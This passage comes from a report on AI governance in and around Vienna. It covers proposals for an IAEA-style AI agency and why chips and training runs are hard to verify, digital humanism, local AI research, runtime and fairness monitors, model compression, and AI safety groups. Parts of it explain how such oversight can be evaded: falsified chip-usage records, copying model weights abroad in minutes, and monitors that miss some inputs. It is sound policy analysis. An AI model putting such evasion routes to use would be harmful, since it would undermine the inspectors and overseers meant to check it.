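Chips in that quantity cost tens of millions of dollars and draw roughly 4 megawatts with their cooling. Few companies make such chips, so an agency with access to their sales records could probably find most clusters of this size. This is the main reply to the objection that AI is only software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that a finished model is intangible, but points out that developing one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy.

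However, an inspector who finds the chips still cannot tell what they have computed. Counting a store of plutonium can reveal that some has been diverted, but chips used in a forbidden training run remain in their racks. A data centre with 100,000 chips could complete such a run in three days and pass an inventory check a week later. Inspectors would need reliable records of how the chips were used, and the data centre's owner would have ample opportunity to falsify them.

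Once training ends, there is much less to find. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill a two-terabyte file. A 10-gigabit connection could send a copy abroad in under half an hour, leaving the original in place. About 30 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold and run the copy, so an agency designed to find clusters of 2,900 chips would have to look for clusters of about 30.

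The agency would also have to keep lowering its threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, whereas the physics of a plutonium bomb does not change. If the requirement halved every year, a run that needs 2,900 chips today would need about 360 in three years. As the threshold fell, the agency would gradually come to inspect ordinary businesses.

### Where the nuclear model fits badly

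*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most studies comparing the two fields stress such differences. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). The chip calculation suggests he is right about finished models but too pessimistic about large training runs.

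*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a problem that better chip records would not solve. An inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but judging what an AI system can do requires an inspector as capable as the system. That claim is probably too strong, because ordinary testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous. However, they cannot easily show that a model is safe, which a safeguards agency would have to certify.

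Another objection is that industry drives AI, whereas, as Röhrlich notes, states largely controlled risky nuclear technology in the 1950s. Companies compete with one another and have trade secrets to protect. Confidentiality would help a little, and Krawec suggests that developers could submit hardware inventories privately, as states do with their nuclear declarations. An AI agency would also have less to offer. Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly to get reactors and expertise, but most of them can already buy access to advanced AI without inspections.

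A more serious difficulty is that the non-proliferation treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and they admit IAEA inspectors only to civilian facilities that they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, the leading countries in AI, which are both among those five. If it made the same exception for them, it would miss most of what it was set up to watch.

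The IAEA also started weak, which is a fair argument for a gradual approach. But Röhrlich writes that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority, and full safeguards came later still. In 2023 OpenAI thought AI systems might surpass experts in most fields within ten years, so an agency that developed at the IAEA's pace could easily come too late.

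Röhrlich also points out that most nuclear crises were disputes about where the line was between peaceful and military uses. Critics often argue that this line is clear for nuclear technology and that AI has none. States settled on the instruments they could all accept, which were not always the most reliable. The lack of an obvious line in AI is therefore no reason to think that governments cannot negotiate one.

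### Iran and North Korea

The IAEA's record in North Korea and Iran supports both sides. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats both cases as successes, because inspectors detected discrepancies in North Korea's declarations and undeclared enrichment in Iran. The North Korean example is sound, since the agency's samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But the claim about Iran is too generous to the agency, because an exile group had publicised the enrichment plant at Natanz before inspectors first visited it.

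Detection did not stop North Korea, which refused a special inspection in 1993, left the IAEA in 1994, expelled the remaining inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran stayed in the treaty but kept enriching uranium, and the agency reported the stockpile as it grew. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235. Israel attacked Iran that month, the day after the board's vote. The United States joined the attack, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Grossi took part in negotiations again in February 2026, and those also ended in war.

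Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, concludes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an AI agency would not be enough to prevent international crises. He thinks it should still know where the largest data centres are and have access to them. This seems right, because inspectors in Iran supplied fairly good information until they lost access, but governments could not agree on what to do with it. An AI agency would have the same trouble and less time, since a model can be copied in minutes, while enriching uranium takes months. Yet a possible settlement between the United States and Iran, both parties to the war, still included a role for the IAEA, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szef MAEA o Zaporożu* (2026).

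Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's methods to see which would work for AI, leaving aside whether there should be an AI agency. The most feasible is a public database modelled on the IAEA's internal one, which collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies comes next, and depends on their goodwill. Compulsory hardware inventories are the closest equivalent to the accounting on which IAEA safeguards are based, but she rates them the least feasible of the three tools she discusses in detail, because they need a central authority that does not exist.

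### AI work at Vienna's other organisations

The IAEA itself deals with AI mostly as a user. Its database software ranks incoming items by their likely relevance to safeguards, and analysts then confirm or discard them. The agency has also held at least two meetings on AI, neither of them about regulating it. A workshop in Vienna in January 2025 covered further uses of AI in verification (IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop*), and the electricity demand of data centres was a main subject of a symposium on AI and nuclear energy (Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*).

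Among the other organisations, only the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has produced a text on AI that countries can enact as law. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, has legal force only in countries that enact it. It covers contracts that software makes without a person reviewing each step. For example, if a factory's purchasing system orders 10,000 valves when the factory has never needed more than 100, the order is not invalid merely because a machine placed it, and it counts as the factory's own act. An optional clause prevents the seller from relying on the order if the factory could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known this.

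The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which is not a UN body, has 57 participating states and meets in the Hofburg. Its Representative on Freedom of the Media has published a policy manual on AI and freedom of expression, which advises governments on protecting free speech when automated systems remove or rank what people post. The OSCE has also discussed military technology but made no comparable progress on it. Under its Vienna Document, states exchange information about their troops and major weapons. The current version, from 2011, does not mention AI, so a state can add autonomous targeting to a weapon it has already declared without reporting the change.

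A 2024 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) on organised crime in South-East Asia describes how fraud gangs use deepfakes and text generators to deceive victims. In 2023 UNIDO launched AIM Global, an alliance of governments, companies and universities that want to bring AI into factories, particularly in developing countries.

The test-ban organisation (CTBTO) monitors the planet for nuclear explosions with more than 300 seismic and other stations. It uses a program called NET-VISA to work out which of the many signals they record come from the same event. The program calculates which set of events would best explain all the signals together, taking into account which stations detected nothing. Human analysts review the results. States have built and paid for this network even though the treaty it is meant to verify has never entered into force.

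## Digital humanism, AI research and AI safety groups in and around Vienna

Vienna's universities have a programme for keeping people in charge of technology, called digital humanism. It began with a workshop at TU Wien, the city's technical university, on 4 and 5 April 2019. Over 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society attended, according to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*. In May, 32 authors issued a position statement, the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (TU Wien, 2019). Eight of them worked at TU Wien, including Hannes Werthner, who initiated the manifesto. Three were at the University of Vienna and eighteen were abroad. The manifesto had 1,269 signatories in February 2025, according to *Volkshochschulen im KI Zeitalter* (Vickers and Aumair, 2025), an article on AI and adult education.

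The manifesto opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web: "The system is failing." Its concerns are monopolies, online extremism, filter bubbles and surveillance. It demands that people shape technology by human values and needs, and sets out eleven principles. Some are political, such as action against technology monopolies and rules that make algorithms fair and transparent. The group that wrote the manifesto was made up mostly of professors, and six of the principles concern research, teaching and the duties of people who build software.

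Under the fifth principle, which matters most for AI, decisions that could affect individual or collective human rights "must continue to be made by humans", who are accountable for them. Automated systems should only support such decisions.

### The institutions that followed

In 2018, before the manifesto existed, the City of Vienna commissioned a study of how to make digital humanism part of its policy. *The Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna* (2020) summarises the study. Michael Stampfer and Michael Strassnig of the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) helped write both the study and the manifesto. The WWTF supported the 2019 workshop and has funded research on digital humanism since 2021. Having a sponsor from the start probably explains the movement's growth better than the number of signatures does.

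TU Wien began a master's course in 2019 and a public lecture series in 2020. In 2023 it gained a UNESCO chair, held by Peter Knees and Julia Neidhardt, who both helped write the manifesto. Three universities started a joint doctoral college in October 2024, with money from the WWTF and the city. WWTF's *Information and Communication Technology 2026* (2026) offers €5 million for projects that pair computer science with the social sciences or humanities, enough for seven to fourteen projects at €350,000 to €700,000 each.

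The latest addition is the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna, announced in June 2026 with Knees as its designated director. Four universities founded it, with support from the city and the federal government. News.at's *Orientierung in turbulenter Zeit* (2026) reports that it is planned to run for ten years and eventually employ 15 to 20 people. The center aims to raise about €1 million a year for research at first, and later up to €3 million. Veronica Kaup-Hasler, the city councillor for science, wants it to set the agenda worldwide. According to WU Vienna's *Center for Digital Humanism Vienna founded* (2026), work was due to start in autumn 2026.

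### Contacts with the weapons campaign

The manifesto does not mention weapons, but its fifth principle covers them because an attack affects the right to life. Read literally, the principle allows software only to support a human decision, so somebody would presumably have to approve each strike. That would be stricter than the treaty Austria wants, which would still allow some weapons to choose their own targets under meaningful human control.

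Austria's foreign ministry took up digital humanism early. On 30 June 2021, foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg and his Czech and Slovak counterparts signed the Poysdorf Declaration on Digital Humanism, less than three months before Austria's online conference on autonomous weapons. *Digital Humanism* (Vitt, 2021) describes the declaration as a text about human rights, disinformation and human-centred technology, and does not mention weapons. The three countries then promoted the idea at a workshop in Brussels in March 2022, and reported to the other EU governments that all participants thought digital humanism important for EU digital policy (Council of the European Union, *High-level workshop on "Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence"*, 2022).

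People from both circles took part in events on autonomous weapons in 2024. On 17 April the ministry held a panel on the ethics of these weapons. TU Wien CAIML's *Ethics of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) advertised it as a "warm up" to the Hofburg conference. Alexander Kmentt introduced the panel, and the panellists included Erich Prem, a University of Vienna philosopher who now organises the annual digital humanism conference. In June the Austrian diplomat Andreas Bilgeri spoke at an online event moderated by Allison Stanger, another of the manifesto's authors (see CAIML's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024)).

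So the diplomats and the digital humanists know each other, but that is not evidence that one group influenced the other. Austria's case for a treaty rests on humanitarian law and on its experience with nuclear weapons, and would probably look much the same without the manifesto. Peace activists made a more direct link. In November 2025, FIfF, a German association of computer scientists, held its yearly conference in Vienna on digital humanism, with talks on war and a discussion of "cyberpeace". FIfF-Kommunikation (2026) records 59 people in the room.

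### Can the principles decide a case?

A common complaint about such principles is that they are too general to settle anything. For example, from 2018 Austria's state employment service tested a program that estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into three groups, which would affect the help they got. A caseworker could overrule the program. The fifth principle seems satisfied if the caseworker knows the client and often changes the result, but a caseworker who has ten minutes per client and almost never changes it is in practice leaving the decision to the program. The manifesto contains no test for whether a program supports a human decision or replaces one.

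In *Principles of digital humanism*, Prem (2024), who belongs to the movement, concedes that developers cannot yet use digital humanism directly as a guideline for building systems and that it lacks proposals for alternative technology. He thinks it may do better at setting limits and at educating the public and decision makers.

Prem does defend its breadth. Cheap hardware made online platforms possible, the platforms collected personal data, the data allowed firms to predict and steer behaviour, and this made a few firms very powerful. Someone who works only on privacy or only on AI ethics will miss most of that chain. This is a good reason to cover many topics, but it doesn't justify leaving each principle vague. Austria's weapons submission is more specific, spelling out what an operator must understand.

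Other critics want to change the philosophy behind digital humanism. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *A conceptual analysis and an argument*, lists human control over technology among its six components and argues for a more political, less human-centred version. Lucci and Osti object to digital humanism's unstated assumptions about what a human being is. These are fair philosophical questions, but answering them would not help the caseworker much.

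### Who does what in AI research

The manifesto's web pages belong to TU Wien's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CAIML), so the centre houses both the movement and technical work. TU Wien has long been strong in symbolic AI, in which a program reasons with explicit rules. It developed DLV, a system dating from the 1990s, with the University of Calabria. A user writes rules, for instance that no nurse may work two shifts in a row, and DLV searches for a solution that satisfies all of them.

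Much of the philosophy and social science comes from the University of Vienna, where Coeckelbergh, Prem and the doctoral college's coordinator, Sophie Lecheler, work. The university also has machine learning groups. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), a research institute with its own graduate school, is in Klosterneuburg, just outside the city. Its computer science research includes verification, machine learning theory and efficient training.

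A national cluster of excellence called Bilateral AI has linked several of these groups since 2024. The University of Linz leads it, and TU Wien, ISTA and WU Vienna, the city's business university, are members. It aims to combine symbolic AI with learned AI. For example, a neural network can read a nurse's handwritten request for a day off better than a rule system can, but only the rule system can guarantee that the resulting roster is legal.

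### Monitoring AI while it runs

A network that recognises road signs will also give an answer when it sees something that is not a road sign. In 2020 Thomas Henzinger, Anna Lukina and Christian Schilling, then all at ISTA, published a way to notice this during use:

1. After training, they run the training images through the network again and record the values of the neurons in one or more of its later layers.
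2. For each class, such as "stop sign", they group similar records and note the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each group. These ranges form a "box".
3. When the network later labels a new image "stop sign", the monitor checks whether the neuron values lie inside one of the boxes for stop signs. If they don't, it raises a warning.

In a layer with only two neurons, for example, the first might have ranged from 2.1 to 3.0 for stop signs in training and the second from 0.2 to 0.9. If an advertisement with a red octagon produces 2.5 and 1.7, the network may still classify it as a stop sign, but the monitor issues a warning because 1.7 is outside the box defined by these ranges.

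The method guarantees only that the monitor will not warn about images used to build the boxes and will always warn when values fall outside them. It can miss an unfamiliar object whose values happen to fall inside a box, or a familiar object that the network mislabels while its values stay inside. The researchers therefore had to measure how well the monitor works, which they did by training networks on some classes of images and then showing them classes they had held back.

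Henzinger's group later built fairness monitors with a statistical guarantee. The monitors need no access to a system's internals. They observe its decisions one at a time and update an estimate of how differently it treats two groups of people.

As a simplified example of the guarantee, suppose an office has approved 60% of 1,000 applications from men and 48% of 1,000 from women. If the cases are independent and the office's behaviour does not change, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate for a group within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the observed one, where n is the number of decisions and δ the accepted risk of error. With δ at 2.5% per group, each margin is 4.7 percentage points, so the monitor can report with 95% confidence that the true gap is between 2.6 and 21.4 points. After 10,000 decisions per group with the same approval rates, the range narrows to between 9 and 15 points, but by then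 the office would have treated many people unequally.

In 2025 members of the group and colleagues elsewhere presented "fairness shields". A shield monitors decisions and overrules some of them, with as little interference as possible, so that the gap is below a set limit after a fixed number of cases. This is a much stronger guarantee than a warning. But the manifesto demands both that algorithms be fair and that humans make the decisions. A shield that overrules a biased official serves the first demand and violates the second, and the manifesto does not rank them.

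### Making large models small

Dan Alistarh's group at ISTA works on compressing AI models. A model's weights usually take up 16 bits each, so a model with 175 billion weights needs 350 gigabytes, more than fits on four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing each weight in three bits reduces this to about 66 gigabytes, which fits on one chip. But three bits allow only eight values, and simply rounding every weight to the nearest of these ruins the model.

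GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and Alistarh published in 2022 with two colleagues at ETH Zurich, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error. Suppose two weights, 1.3 and 1.4, must be rounded to whole numbers and their inputs are always equal. Together they multiply the input by 2.7. Ordinary rounding gives 1 and 1, or 2 in total. GPTQ would round the first weight to 1 and add the missing 0.3 to the second, which becomes 1.7 and rounds to 2. The total is now 3, so the error is 0.3 instead of 0.7. In a real model the inputs are only partly correlated, so the method uses a small sample of text to work out how much of each error the other weights can correct.

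The team compressed OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, in about four hours on a single chip. They measured the loss in quality by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. The original model scored 8.34 on a standard test. GPTQ raised this to 8.37 at four bits and 8.68 at three, while plain rounding at three bits raised it to over 7,000. These figures measure only prediction, and a compressed model can lose more on harder tasks.

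By 2025 the group had moved on to training. Its Quartet method does most of the arithmetic in training with 4-bit numbers, which the newest chips process several times faster than 16-bit ones.

This is mostly good news for digital humanists. Jens Schneider, the rector of TU Wien, hopes to "democratise" AI and get it away from the "tech bros", and a university that can run a large model on its own machines depends less on them. But it would make the work of an atomic-energy-style inspectorate harder. The trillion-weight model that needed about 30 chips at 16 bits per weight would need about eight at four bits, and a copy could be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in seven minutes. Four-bit training would also make searching for large clusters less effective. If it doubled the speed of a run, a developer could do the work of 2,900 chips with 1,450, although the number of operations, on which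 the EU's threshold is based, would stay the same.

### Effective altruism and AI safety

Vienna has a local effective altruism group that holds meetups. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. In July 2024 the American research organisation FAR.AI brought more than 100 people to its Vienna Alignment Workshop on AI safety, scheduled before a major machine learning conference in the city. Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute had also come from abroad for the weapons conference that April.

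Digital humanists and effective altruists both want people to stay in control of AI, but they worry about different things. The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism covers monopolies and surveillance, but not machines that might escape human control. Prem thinks it improbable that a superintelligence will make humans obsolete, and says the idea shows a disregard for people that is alien to digital humanism. He is criticising writers who expect such a future as the next step in evolution. Most effective altruists think it could happen and want to prevent it, so they disagree with digital humanists about how likely it is and how much of today's research should go into preventing it.
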